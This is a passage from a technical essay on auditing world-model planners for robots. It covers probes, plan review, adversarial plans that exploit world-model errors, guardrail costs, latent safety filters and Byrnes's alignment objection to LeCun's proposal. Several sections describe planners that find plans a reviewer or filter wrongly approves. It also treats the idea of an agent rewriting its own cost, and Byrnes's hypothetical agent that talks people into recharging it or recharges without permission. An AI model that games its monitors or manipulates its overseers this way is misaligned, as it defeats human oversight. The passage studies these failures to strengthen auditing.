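Alex Mallen and colleagues obtained a more hopeful result in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023). They fine-tuned language models to make systematic mistakes whenever "Bob" appeared in the prompt, then trained linear probes on the models' internal states. The best probe recovered 89% of the gap between the truthful and untruthful settings, and 75% on questions harder than those it was trained on. So a simple probe can find the correct answer even when the model's output is wrong. However, the models learned their mistakes in a brief fine-tuning stage, so the correct answer may have been easier to find in them than in a system that learned from the start to produce whatever convinces people.

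The test closest to the vault is *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), by Fabien Roger and colleagues. They built four text datasets in which several measurements indicate whether some outcome occurred, but something can tamper with them. The task is to tell real successes from cases where tampering makes all the measurements indicate success. Their methods beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell well short of perfect detection.

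The same test would be easy to run on a world model. A researcher could place a picture of the cube in front of the simulated camera, move the real cube elsewhere, and see which of the two positions the probe outputs. If the model receives only one image, the probe would have to output the pictured position, because nothing in the image shows that the cube is only a picture. If the model also received images of the picture being put in place, its latent state could contain the real position. The simulator would supply the true answer, which the vault's owners don't have.

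## Checking a plan before it is carried out

A policy is a network that maps each observation directly to an action, so an auditor checking a robot controlled by a policy sees one command at a time. A planner also produces the later actions, with their predicted states and costs, so the auditor can examine the whole plan before the robot carries it out.

Operators of humanoid robots already check planned motions before the robot carries them out. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a display that shows the planned motion as a transparent robot and turns an arm red when it can't easily reach a pose. In the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest for disaster-response robots, a team used such previews to get its robot out of a car step by step, because a fall would have lost the competition. The computer calculates these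 previews from the robot's known lengths and joints, so they are seldom wrong about where the arm will go. A learned world model also has to predict how the cup, the coffee and the kettle will respond, and it can be badly wrong about those.

### How to inspect a plan

On the coffee robot, an inspection would go as follows.

1. Log the search. The computer saves the camera image, the encoded state and every candidate that the planner scored, with its predicted states and costs. A log of the winning plan alone wouldn't show what it beat.
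2. Translate the predicted states. A decoder turns them into images, or probes read out quantities such as the cup's height and tilt.
3. Compare the costs. The auditor sets the winner beside the runners-up and looks for the predicted state that decided the ranking.
4. Approve or reject. The auditor rejects any plan that breaks a limit the team chose beforehand, such as a maximum tilt. If no candidate passes, the robot stays still and calls a person.
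5. Hold the robot to the plan. If the measured motion departs from the approved one, the robot stops.

Researchers have built most of these steps, usually with a second AI model as the reviewer. *Reimagination with Test-time Observation Interventions* (2025) builds on DINO-WM, a world model that predicts the outputs of Meta's DINOv2 image encoder, and decodes those predictions into images. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, then picks one of the proposed plans, or asks for a human if none of them seems safe.

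*VPTwin* (Xiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar review to a real two-armed robot. A vision-language model proposes an action, and a physics simulator runs it ten times with slightly different friction, mass and object positions. A video model uses those runs to predict what the real camera would see. The vision-language model then judges both the simulation and the predicted video. It can revise a rejected action up to three times, and if nothing passes, the robot doesn't move.

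Xiao and colleagues also carried out the rejected plans, so they could count the reviewer's mistakes. In seven attempts to grasp a cup, it approved three plans that worked and rejected four that failed. In five attempts to open and close a drawer, it approved all five plans, and all worked. An earlier method that reviewed plans only in simulation approved nine plans across the two tasks, and five of those failed. A second predictor, trained on real video, seems to have caught errors that the simulator missed. But eight approved plans working in a row is weak evidence, since a reviewer whose approved plans failed 30% of the time would still get that result about 6% of the time (0.7⁸ ≈ 0.06).

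Step 5 conflicts with model-predictive control, because approval covers only the first action or two and the auditor has to repeat the review every time the robot replans. *Auriga Technical Report* (2026) describes software between an AI model and a robot that replays exactly the trajectory the model previewed and stops if the robot strays beyond a set tolerance. Approval then covers the whole trajectory, but the robot can't adjust its grip when the cup starts to slip.

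### Searching longer can make the plan worse

Inspecting a plan is useful only if the predicted outcome is informative about the real one. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, found that a planner's search can make the prediction uninformative. They compare planning with a known weakness of image classifiers. If a computer keeps adjusting an image until a classifier is confident that it shows a cat, the result may be a mosaic of coloured blocks. A classifier assigned one such mosaic a probability of 0.99 for "tabby cat".

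A planner can do the same thing to a world model. Write the predicted cost of a plan a as

Ĉ(a) = C(a) − ε(a)

where C(a) is the cost that the plan would really incur and ε(a) is the amount by which the world model underestimates it. A plan can have a low Ĉ because C is low or because ε is high, and the planner has no way to tell which. In the earlier example, the straight route through the kettle had a cost of 12 and the detour a cost of 6. If the world model failed to predict most of the contact and underestimated the straight route by 8, that route would score 4 and win. The more candidates the planner tries, the more likely it is to come across one with a large ε.

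Tian and colleagues call a plan genuine if it works when carried out, and adversarial if it fails although the world model predicted success. They started with two world models that other researchers had released, DINO-WM and LeWorldModel. They used DINO-WM for Wall, a task in which an agent must go through a door between two rooms. They used LeWorldModel for TwoRoom, a similar navigation task, and for the Cube task with the robot arm. Wall had 148 problems and the other two tasks had 200 each, and every problem had its own start and goal.

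The planner was the cross-entropy method in its released configuration, which runs 30 iterations and keeps the best 30 of 300 action sequences in each. Normally the robot carries out only the last plan. Tian and colleagues instead ran the plan from every iteration in the simulator, always from the same starting position, to see when the search found a working plan and whether it kept it.

On Wall, the success rate peaked at 0.56 after 11 iterations and then fell to 0.39 after 30. When the search ran for 60 iterations, the rate fell to 0.28. The predicted cost kept falling throughout, so anyone reading the log would have seen steady improvement. The success rate fell less on the other two tasks. From its peak to the last iteration, it dropped four percentage points on Cube, to 0.64, and three on TwoRoom, to 0.77.

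The size of the loss is clearer for individual problems. At some point in the 30 iterations, the search had a working plan for 122 of the 148 Wall problems. For 64 of those, the final plan failed. Tian and colleagues call this fraction the adversarial rate:

adversarial rate = 64 / 122 ≈ 52%

The final plans solved the other 58 of the 148 problems, a success rate of 39%, although the planner had found solutions to 82% of all the problems.

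The test was repeated on more tasks, on a third released model called JEPA-WM, and with a second planner, MPPI (model predictive path integral control). MPPI averages its candidate plans, giving more weight to those with a lower cost.

| World model | Task | Planner | Solved at some iteration | Lost by the end | Adversarial rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINO-WM | Wall | MPPI | 111 | 75 | 68% |
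| DINO-WM | Wall | Cross-entropy | 122 | 64 | 52% |
| LeWorldModel | Reacher | Cross-entropy | 137 | 64 | 47% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | MPPI | 110 | 35 | 32% |
| LeWorldModel | Cube | MPPI | 151 | 25 | 17% |
| LeWorldModel | Cube | Cross-entropy | 152 | 25 | 16% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | Cross-entropy | 104 | 15 | 14% |
| LeWorldModel | PushT | Cross-entropy | 178 | 15 | 8% |
| LeWorldModel | TwoRoom | Cross-entropy | 165 | 12 | 7% |
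| LeWorldModel | TwoRoom | MPPI | 185 | 13 | 7% |
| JEPA-WM | PushT | Cross-entropy | 48 | 3 | 6% |
| DINO-WM | PushT | Cross-entropy | 46 | 0 | 0% |
| DINO-WM | PointMaze | Cross-entropy | 50 | 0 | 0% |

Six of the thirteen combinations lost at most 8% of the problems they had solved, so adversarial plans are not inevitable. But one world model, with the same planner, lost 52% on Wall and none on PushT or PointMaze, so an auditor has to run the test on each task. About 50 problems are enough for a first test, according to Tian and colleagues. The test needs a simulator, or a real set-up that someone can return to the same starting state thirty times per problem.

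The PointMaze row helps to explain an earlier, more optimistic result. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025), Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues measured the gap between predicted and true distance to the goal on PointMaze, with DINO-WM as their base model. The gap grew during the search with a planner that follows gradients, but was practically zero with the cross-entropy method, a sampling planner. Tian and colleagues also found no adversarial plans on PointMaze. The conclusion that sampling planners are robust held on that task but doesn't carry over to Wall.

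The Wall result has an unusual cause, which makes its numbers look worse than those of a typical case. In the released training data, the agent moves two units per unit of action in the images but only one in the stored positions. The model learned both, so it predicted that an action would move the agent half as far as it actually does, and the planner chose actions that were too large. When Tian and colleagues fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, the adversarial rate dropped to 5% and success rose to 0.82. I still expect faults like this in real robot data, and the standard test of prediction error had not revealed this one.

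### Why the log does not expose a failing plan

An auditor doesn't need every plan to be sound, as long as the bad ones can be recognised. For each problem that the search had solved at some point, Tian and colleagues scored every later plan, some of which still worked and some of which had turned adversarial. They measured each score by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the score rates a randomly chosen failing plan as more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

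| Score | AUROC on Wall | AUROC on Cube |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance from the predicted end state to the nearest training example | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other novelty scores | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Largest single action | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Share of actions outside the training range | 0.63 | 0.56 |

An auditor would look first at the predicted cost, but on Wall it separates working plans from failing ones no better than a coin toss. Choosing the plan with the lower predicted cost within one problem is worse still. Tian and colleagues could compare a failing final plan with an earlier working one on 61 Wall problems and 21 Cube problems, and the failing plan had the lower predicted cost in all 82. This is to be expected, since the planner dropped the working plan because it found one with a lower predicted cost.

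Translating the predicted states into images or coordinates doesn't help much either. On Wall, the predicted end state of every adversarial plan but one was as close to the training data as a real image is, and on Cube this was true of 95% of the plans. In one example, DINO-WM predicts that the agent reaches the goal, but in the simulator the agent ends up on the wrong side of the wall. Even an accurate decoder would draw the agent at the goal, and an accurate probe would output the goal's coordinates, because the prediction itself is wrong.

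Limits on actions catch some bad plans. When Tian and colleagues clipped every sampled action to the range in the training data, the adversarial rate on Wall fell from 52% to 37%. The rate on Cube stayed at 16% because the adversarial plans there used ordinary actions in a combination that the model mispredicted. Clipping also reduced success on Cube and TwoRoom.

### Reading the actions back from the prediction

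Unlike an adversarial image, a plan includes actions that its predicted states can be checked against. If the states follow from the actions, it should be possible to infer what the robot did between any two consecutive states. Tian and colleagues' round-trip check does this with a small inverse-dynamics network, which takes two states and estimates the action that connects them. They trained the network on real consecutive images from the world model's training data.

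The models in the study predict one state for every block of five actions. Two consecutive states are enough to recover the sum of the actions in a block but not the individual actions, because an agent that goes right and then up arrives at the same place as one that goes up and then right. On TwoRoom, the network recovered the sum of each block with an R² of 0.96, while a network trained to recover single actions scored −0.04, no better than guessing the average.

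For a plan with H blocks, the check computes

r(a) = (1/H) Σ ‖g(ŝ[t], ŝ[t+1]) − sum(a[t])‖²

where ŝ[t] and ŝ[t+1] are consecutive predicted states, g is the inverse-dynamics network and sum(a[t]) is the total of the planned actions in block t. The planner then minimises Ĉ(a) + λ·r(a) instead of Ĉ(a) alone.

Suppose a plan tells the agent to move 3 cm to the right five times, so the sum is 15. The world model underestimates the effect, and its two predicted states look like states that were 6 cm of commands apart in the training recordings. The network reads back 6, and the penalty is (15 − 6)² = 81. An honest plan with a sum of 6 might read back as 6.5, with a penalty of 0.25. The honest plan wins if

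λ · [r(adversarial) − r(genuine)] > Ĉ(genuine) − Ĉ(adversarial)

In words, the adversarial plan's extra inconsistency has to outweigh its undeserved advantage in predicted cost.

The check raised success on Wall after all 30 iterations from 0.39 to 0.76 and cut the adversarial rate from 52% to 10%. On Cube, it raised success from 0.64 to 0.79. With JEPA-WM and the MPPI planner, success on Wall rose from 0.56 to 0.94. The check required no retraining of the world model and added 0.2% to the planning time on Wall and 3.1% on Cube. Stopping the search early was less effective, as the best iteration on Wall reached 0.56.

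The check is less useful when the planner is already sound. On the six combinations with low adversarial rates, it brought no significant gain, and success on PushT with JEPA-WM fell from 0.67 to 0.52. The benefit also shrinks when the robot can replan. With two plans per episode on Wall, success was 0.88 with the ordinary planner and 0.89 with the checked one. A second plan can make up for a bad first one in a maze, but it can't undo a mistake like spilling a cup.

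Tian and colleagues designed the penalty to rank candidate plans for the same problem, so even a penalty that does this well may have no threshold that separates safe plans from unsafe ones. Once the penalty is part of the cost, the planner also searches for plans that score well on the check. When the search ran for twice as many iterations on Wall, success with the check fell from 0.76 to 0.65, probably because a longer search finds plans that exploit errors in both networks. An auditor might do better to keep one consistency test out of the planner's cost and use it only for review.

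### Why a good average score does not certify a plan

Developers usually report a world model's average prediction accuracy on recorded data. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound on how much worse a JEPA's plans can be than the best possible plans, and this bound depends on a quantity other than average accuracy.

Let V(a) be the probability that the action sequence a leads to the goal. Let a* be the best sequence and ã the one the planner chooses. The regret is V(a*) − V(ã), the chance of success that the planner gave away. For a plan of T steps, the bound is

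expected regret ≤ 2 · T · c · √( max over a of R(a) )

R(a) measures how badly the model predicts what follows action a, and c is a constant that depends on how often the start and goal states occur in the data. The bound takes the maximum of R(a) over actions, so it uses the error on the action whose results the model predicts worst.

The reason is easiest to see for a plan with one step. Let V̂ be the model's estimate of V. Leaving out some technical terms, the regret splits into three parts:

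V(a*) − V(ã) = [V(a*) − V̂(a*)] + [V̂(a*) − V̂(ã)] + [V̂(ã) − V(ã)]

The middle part can't be positive, because the planner chose ã for having the highest estimate. The first part is the model's error on the best action, and the last is its error on the chosen one, the same overestimate that adversarial plans exploit. Nobody knows beforehand which actions these will be, so the proof replaces both errors with the largest possible one, which gives the factor 2. The factor T appears because each step can add a new error.

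Suppose the robot has 100 possible actions, and R(a) is 0.0001 for 99 of them and 0.25 for the last. The average is about 0.0026. With T = 1 and c = 1, a bound based on the average would limit the regret to 2·√0.0026 ≈ 0.10, but the actual bound is 2·√0.25 = 1. Regret here is a difference between two probabilities, which can't exceed 1 anyway, so the actual bound guarantees nothing.

A large bound removes the guarantee, but the plans may still be good because the planner may never choose the action that the model predicts least accurately. A small bound wouldn't guarantee that an individual plan is good, since R(a) and the regret are both averages over states, starts and goals. The multi-step version also assumes that each action has exactly one possible outcome, so it doesn't cover the cup that may or may not slip. In practice, no one could measure the maximum over every movement a robot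 arm can make.

The world model's average error can be bounded, but only at the start of the planner's search. Planners usually draw their first candidates at random from a bell curve. For a four-legged robot, this means unrelated commands to eight joints, unlike the coordinated walking in the training data. In *Skill-JEPA*, Couso Coddou, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave the world model a learned code for short action sequences and trained that code to follow the same bell curve. They proved that the average error on the planner's first candidates is at most the average error on the training data plus a penalty for any mismatch between the two distributions. Success on goals 80 steps away rose from 42% to 62%. But the proof covers a single prediction step and no longer applies directly once the planner starts to concentrate on the lowest-cost candidates. On the Wall task, plans went wrong at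 that later stage.

### Using the world model to judge other systems' plans

A world model can still be useful for reviewing plans from other sources even if it is unreliable on plans found by searching against it. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, showed this with the three-level H-JEPA model on the AntMaze task. They saved 300 simulator states and, for each one, collected eight candidate plans from each of three sources: a long gradient search against the world model, recorded actions from similar states in the training data, and a proposal network they had trained on recordings to suggest actions that lead from the current state towards a given goal. They ran each plan from its saved state and compared the real outcome with the prediction.

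| Source of the plans | Rank correlation of predicted and real outcomes | How often the model picked the best of eight | Real error of the plan it picked | Average underestimate of the error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long search | −0.03 | 12% | 24.3 | 17.4 |
| Recorded actions | 0.41 | 27% | 30.1 | 1.9 |
| Proposal network | 0.28 | 22% | 23.0 | 1.2 |

A rank correlation of 1 means the model put the plans in the right order, and 0 means its order was unrelated to the real one. Picking at random would find the best of eight plans 12.5% of the time. The same frozen model ranked plans usefully when nobody had optimised them against it, but its rankings of plans from its own search were useless. Recorded actions were the easiest to rank but had the worst results, because they were not chosen for the current goal.

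Liu and colleagues then built a planner in which a proposal network generates plans and the world model is used only to choose among them. On AntMaze it succeeded in 78.7% of episodes, against 67.6% for the original search, with about 80 times less computation. Five short rounds of gradient improvement, with a penalty for straying from the original proposal, raised success to 89.1%. A single unchecked proposal succeeded in only 44.7% of episodes, so checking plans with the world model made a large difference. On Cube and one navigation task, however, a single proposal solved everything, and checking added nothing.

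*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) reports a similar benefit for an end-to-end robot model. When a JEPA-based world model chose among eight actions that the robot model proposed, success rose from 65% to 77% across 16 simulated tasks. The paper also found that predictions have to reach roughly as far as the goal. With predictions of five steps, the world model ranked an expert's actions reliably above random ones only for targets five to ten steps away, while the tasks took 16 to 53 steps. Even when the simulator itself served as a perfect predictor, success fell from 92% to 41% as the target moved from five to twenty steps away. The distance to a far-off goal is a poor guide to progress, because a good plan may first have to move away from the goal, as the coffee robot does when it lifts the cup over the kettle.

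These results suggest that a reviewer, human or automatic, should see plans that did not come from a long search against the same world model. The decoded version of the plan that wins such a search mostly shows a person the model's mistake in a convincing form. Including plans from early in the search or from a proposal network would be better, as would testing the winning plan with a separate predictor, as Xiao and colleagues did. Retraining the same world model several times is a weaker safeguard. When Tian and colleagues penalised plans on which five versions of DINO-WM disagreed, success on Wall was 0.61, compared with 0.76 for the round-trip check.

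Even under good conditions, the review is too weak to act as a safety gate. In Liu and colleagues' test, the world model failed to pick the best of the proposal network's eight plans 78% of the time. That is good enough to raise average success, but it gives little assurance that the chosen plan won't spill the coffee. The proposal network also makes auditing harder. It determines which plans the world model evaluates, and it is a trained network with no readable list of goals, so part of the robot's behaviour no longer comes from the cost module.

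If a planner can revise a rejected plan and resubmit it, each rejection gives it information about what the reviewer will accept. Xiao and colleagues allowed three revisions, which is probably too few to matter. With thousands of attempts, I expect the planner would find plans that the reviewer approves by mistake, just as the longer search on Wall found plans that the world model scored too favourably.

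## Reading and constraining what the system aims at

The planner ranks its candidates by cost, so an auditor has to read the cost function to learn what the coffee robot is pursuing. LeCun's paper proposes a cost with many terms, some of which a person could read. The research systems released so far mostly use a single distance, which takes one line of code but can reward the wrong states.

### The cost formula

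LeCun defines the cost of a state s as a weighted sum:

C(s) = Σ uᵢ·ICᵢ(s) + Σ vⱼ·TCⱼ(s)

Each ICᵢ is a term of the intrinsic cost, each TCⱼ is a term of the critic, and the weights uᵢ and vⱼ set how much each term counts. For the coffee robot, IC₁ might be the force on the gripper, IC₂ the amount of liquid on the counter, and TC₁ an estimate of how much liquid will be on the counter one second from now.

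The weights are ordinary numbers. If the weight on force, u₁, is 1 and the weight on spilled coffee, u₂, is 5, a unit of spilled coffee counts as much as five units of force. But the configurator sets the weights and can change them from task to task, so the auditor needs a log of the weights used for every plan. LeCun calls the configurator the "most mysterious" part of his proposal and leaves open how it would learn to break a task into subgoals. If the configurator could set a guardrail's weight to zero, the auditor would learn very little from reading the guardrail's code.

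A person can also read a fixed term if the designers wrote it as ordinary code. This suits many of LeCun's examples for robots, such as force overloads, dangerous temperatures and a low battery, because sensors measure them in familiar units. But sensors measure only the robot's present state. For planning, the cost module must compute the term for predicted states, which are latent, so a network first has to estimate quantities such as future force from the latent state.

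The critic is a trained network, so the formula shows where its output goes but not how it arrives at it. The auditor can at least find out what it learned to predict. In the simplest version, training on the states in memory reduces the error

‖IC(s[τ+δ]) − TC(s[τ])‖²

where τ is the time of a past state and δ is how far ahead the critic looks. An auditor can run the same comparison on the robot's logs. If the critic gave a leaning cup a low number and a spill followed, it is wrong about leaning cups. The check works only for states that the robot has been in, though, and the planner also asks for estimates of states it has never reached. Some of the stored states may also come from the world model's imagination, so the critic can learn from the world model's mistakes.

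LeCun rules out changing the intrinsic cost, whether through learning or outside modification. Otherwise, a robot could retrain its own measure of spilled coffee and lower its cost without wiping the counter. He also suggests that the configurator should change only the weights of the intrinsic terms, because more complex changes could make the basic drives hard to control, "including cost terms that implement safety guardrails". He would let the configurator adjust the critic much more freely.

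This gives the auditor some stability, because a fixed term means the same from one audit to the next. Taken literally, the ban on outside modification would also stop engineers from correcting a badly chosen term, so it presumably applies to a robot in operation and not to the next version. The larger limitation is that LeCun assigns subgoals to the critic, and for these he imagines a trained network that measures how far the world is from a condition such as "is the nut set on the screw?" The trained part of the formula, which nobody can read, would then determine most of what the robot does from minute to minute.

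### The cost that released systems use

Released planners seldom have any of this. You, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold*, review the costs in DINO-WM, V-JEPA 2, LeWorldModel and PLDM, another latent world model. In every case the user supplies a goal image, and the planner minimises the distance between the predicted final state and the latent state of that image. In LeWorldModel the distance is the squared Euclidean one:

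cost = ‖ŝ[T] − s[goal]‖²

In code, this cost is `((z_pred - z_goal) ** 2).sum()`. It has no weights to log, no critic to test, and no term for anything that happens on the way to the goal. A coffee robot with this cost could push the kettle aside to reach the tray, and the plan's cost would rise only to the extent that the kettle's new position changed the predicted final latent state.

You and colleagues examined what this cost rewards in TwoRoom, where an agent has to pass through a doorway to reach a goal in the other room. They placed the agent at every position on a grid, encoded the image and computed the cost. Within 12 pixels of the goal, the cost put the positions in almost the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.91 with the length of the shortest path. Over the whole map the correlation was −0.17. Some regions far from the goal had a much lower cost than their surroundings,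 and in every failed episode the agent got stuck in one of them. LeWorldModel reached 91% of goals that were 25 steps away and 27% of goals that were 75 steps away.

The latent states did contain the agent's position. When You and colleagues drew a two-dimensional map of the latent states using only each state's nearest neighbours, the map kept the layout of the two rooms nearly intact. Methods based on straight-line distance folded the rooms onto each other. As on the Cube task, a good probe could have read the position correctly without revealing that the planner preferred the wrong corner. The grid of costs does show this preference. But an engineer can draw such a grid only when the state has two or three dimensions, and the state of a kitchen has more.

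Their remedy is to measure distance along a chain of neighbouring training images instead of straight through the latent space. This raised the success rate on the 75-step goals to 94.6% without retraining. The chain might also help auditors, because every link is a recorded image. A person could look through the images between the predicted state and the goal to see the route the cost is based on.

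In *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) addressed the same problem by training the cost. Their planner used I-JEPA, an image encoder from Meta, and tended to favour positions that looked close to the goal but lay behind a wall. They added a small network, called an adapter, that transforms the predicted state and the goal before one is subtracted from the other. They trained the adapter on the planner's own attempts, mainly using the rule that images late in a successful attempt should cost less than earlier ones. Success rose from 54% to 98% on a task with a wall and a doorway, and from 82% to 96% in a maze.

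The drawback is that the cost now contains a trained network, much like the critic in LeCun's formula. The auditor loses less than it might seem, because the preference for the wrong side of the wall was not visible in the original formula either. On 16 cases with the wall and doorway in new places, the adapted cost ordered 85.8% of pairs correctly by true distance, against 71.9% for the raw cost. Someone relying on the adapted cost would still have to find out where it gets the other 14% wrong.

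### Guardrails as a price

LeCun addresses the missing terms with guardrails. His 2026 slides show a task cost on the final predicted state and guardrail costs on the states along the way. They also describe the planner as searching for actions "subject to safety guardrails". In engineering, a planner can accept a higher guardrail cost if the plan does well enough on the task, whereas "subject to" normally introduces a condition that every plan has to meet.

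Suppose the coffee robot can carry the cup around an open laptop (plan A) or over its keyboard, which is quicker (plan B).

| Plan | Task cost | Guardrail cost | Total with weight 1 | Total with weight 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, around the laptop | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| B, over the laptop | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

With a guardrail weight of 1, the planner picks B, although the guardrail works as designed. The weight has to exceed the difference in task cost divided by the guardrail's reading, (2 − 0.5)/1 = 1.5, to stop the planner from picking B. If the network that detects the laptop has low confidence and outputs 0.1 instead of 1, the weight has to exceed 1.5/0.1 = 15. If the network outputs 0, no weight is large enough.

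Setting a very large weight in advance also causes problems. With a weight of 16, a false reading of 0.1 on a harmless plan adds 1.6 to its total, and the robot starts avoiding things that aren't there. The right weight also depends on how much better the forbidden plan scores on the task than the alternatives, which changes from kitchen to kitchen. So an auditor who reads "laptop guardrail, weight 2" learns that the designers thought of laptops, but can't tell from that whether the robot will avoid them.

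Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, found this problem in a simulated task where a robot arm lifts a green block from between two red ones. They trained a Dreamer agent with a penalty for toppling the red blocks and tried a range of weights for it. The agent still toppled one in 36% of 50 attempts, because the reward for lifting the green block outweighed the penalty. They acknowledge that further tuning might have helped. Dreamer applies the penalty during training rather than during a search, but the trade-off between task and penalty is the same.

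### Hard constraints and safety filters

With a hard constraint, the planner can't accept a guardrail violation in exchange for a lower task cost. It minimises the task cost only over plans whose guardrail reading stays below a limit at every step. With a limit of 0.05, the robot would reject plan B even if the detector reported 0.1, however quick the plan was. The designers have to choose a limit instead of a weight, and a detector that wrongly reports 0 would still let the plan through.

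A limit on each state separately can also come too late, because a cup can be past saving before any coffee has left it. Control engineers handle this with Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method for finding the states from which failure has become unavoidable. Nakamura and colleagues applied it in the latent space of a world model. Their safety value is

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′) }

where z is a latent state, z′ is the state that the world model predicts after action a, and ℓ is a classifier whose output is negative for a failure. If a leaning cup has ℓ = 0.6 but even the best next action leads to a state with V = −0.2, then V(z) = −0.2. Nothing has spilled yet, but the robot can no longer prevent it.

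If the safety value one step ahead, after the proposed action, is above a set margin, the filter lets the robot carry out the action. Otherwise a separate safety policy takes over. In one recorded sequence with the red blocks, the safety value turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, while the classifier detected a failure only at step 28, when they had fallen. The filter reduced toppling from 36% to 20% of attempts and raised successful lifts from 64% to 80%. An existing method that estimates the risk of each action reduced toppling to 22%, but at that setting it left 70% of attempts unfinished.

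Nakamura and colleagues also tested the filter on a real arm lifting an open bag of sweets. The world model learned from 1,300 recordings, including 150 demonstrations that spilled sweets, and people labelled the failures by hand. A policy they had deliberately trained badly often spilled about 85% of the bag. With the filter, some runs still spilled sweets, but only one lost 5% or more.

The approach assumes that people can recognise the failure in an image, that the recordings include examples of it, and that the encoder keeps whatever distinguishes it from a safe state. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), the labels likewise mark visible hazards. A hot plate may look just like a cold one on camera, and more labelling would not help. The value V also depends on the world model's predictions. Nakamura and colleagues write that even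 a perfect solution would give assurance only relative to the training data. When they trained a simulated car's world model on recordings without right turns, the filter classified states as unsafe if the only escape was to the right. That error was cautious, but a world model can equally fail to predict a danger.

*AnySafe* (2025) makes the constraint easier to read by letting the user specify it while the robot is running, with a picture of the forbidden state, such as a cup above a laptop. The filter then forbids every state whose latent similarity to the picture passes a calibrated threshold. But the method depends on states with similar latents being similarly dangerous, and the results on TwoRoom are a reason to test that before trusting it.

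### A certificate that hides a blind spot

Engineers can attach a statistical guarantee to such a filter by conformal calibration, which sets a threshold from examples held back from training. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, did this in a simulated maze where a planner steers a ball and a block sits at a random place. The block is visible in the camera images but not included in the ball's position and speed readings. An action counts as a hazard if the ball touches a wall or the block during the action or while braking afterwards.

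To accept at most 2% of hazards, they took one hazard from each of 598 recorded episodes and sorted the danger scores. They set the threshold at the 11th lowest score, because 0.02 × (598 + 1) = 11.98, which rounds down to 11. The filter refuses any action that scores at or above the threshold and brakes instead. A new hazard drawn in the same way then has at most a 2% chance of scoring below the threshold. This guarantee holds for any classifier, but a poor one refuses more safe actions.

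Mootz and colleagues compared three sources of information for a filter: the latent state that the planner uses, the latent state of a world model that also learned to predict the safety labels, and the filter's own small encoder, trained only on those labels. They also built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and a hazard in the other.

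| Filter reads from | All hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Scene pairs told apart | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planner's latent state | 1.8% | 15.3% | 0% | 30% | 39% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 2.1% | 11.6% | 10% | 32% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 2.1% | 2.9% | 86% | 16% | 72% |

All three filters accepted about 2% of hazards overall, but the one on the planner's latent state accepted 15.3% of the hazards that the block caused, and it didn't distinguish the two scenes in any pair. The world model had received images of the block but discarded that information. An auditor who saw only the certificate would have approved all three filters. To find the failure, the auditor would have needed the miss rate for each kind of hazard or the paired scenes.

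They also propose a measure that an auditor can compute from labelled recordings before anyone builds a filter. The auditor groups similar latent states and actions into cells, then calculates the share of safe actions that are in a cell with a hazard. If one cell holds 10 safe actions and a hazard, and another holds 30 safe actions and no hazard, this overlap is 10/40 = 25%. A filter that makes one decision per cell and blocks every recorded hazard has to refuse the whole first cell, and therefore at least 25% of the safe actions. The overlap was 96–97% for the planner's latent state and 44–46% for the separate encoder. Changing the number of cells changed these figures but left the designs in much the same order.

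This is one of the clearer cases in which an extra module helps. Adding the separate encoder required no changes to the planner or the world model. The ball reached as many goals as it did without a filter, while wall contacts fell from 37% of episodes to 6% and block contacts from 11% to 1%. However, these results come from one simulated maze, and the 2% guarantee applies to the random actions in the recordings. A planner's actions aren't random, and if the danger score were part of its cost, the search could exploit the filter's errors as it does the world model's. Mootz and colleagues list extending the guarantee to planner-chosen actions as future work.

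### Byrnes's objection

The guardrails above forbid outcomes that people can identify, such as a toppled block. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, is concerned with the aims of a much more capable agent. In *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), he argues that nobody knows how to write an intrinsic cost that would make such an agent controllable or kind, and that LeCun's suggestions would more likely produce the opposite.

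Byrnes argues that if the cost rises as the battery runs down, an agent that predicts people might decline to recharge it can lower its expected cost by talking them into it or by arranging to recharge without their permission. He reasons the same way about pain and curiosity, both on LeCun's list. These are examples of instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal makes it useful to stay switched on, gain resources and prevent changes to the goal. Deleting these three ordinary drives wouldn't solve the problem, he argues, because an agent may need curiosity to learn at all, and a harmless goal such as designing a better solar cell has the same side effects.

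This is mostly an objection to the choice of aims. The battery term is easy to read, perhaps two lines of code. But the example also shows that reading the term does little to help an auditor predict how the system will treat people, because those two lines don't mention them.

LeCun suggests cost terms that make the agent find people's joy pleasant and their pain unpleasant, but doesn't say how to compute them. Byrnes guesses at a method, though he admits that LeCun may have meant something else. People would watch video from the robot and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether somebody nearby is in pain or is praising the robot. Engineers would train a network to predict a weighted average of the ratings, then freeze it and install it in the intrinsic cost. The frozen network would be immutable, as LeCun requires, but no easier to read than the critic.

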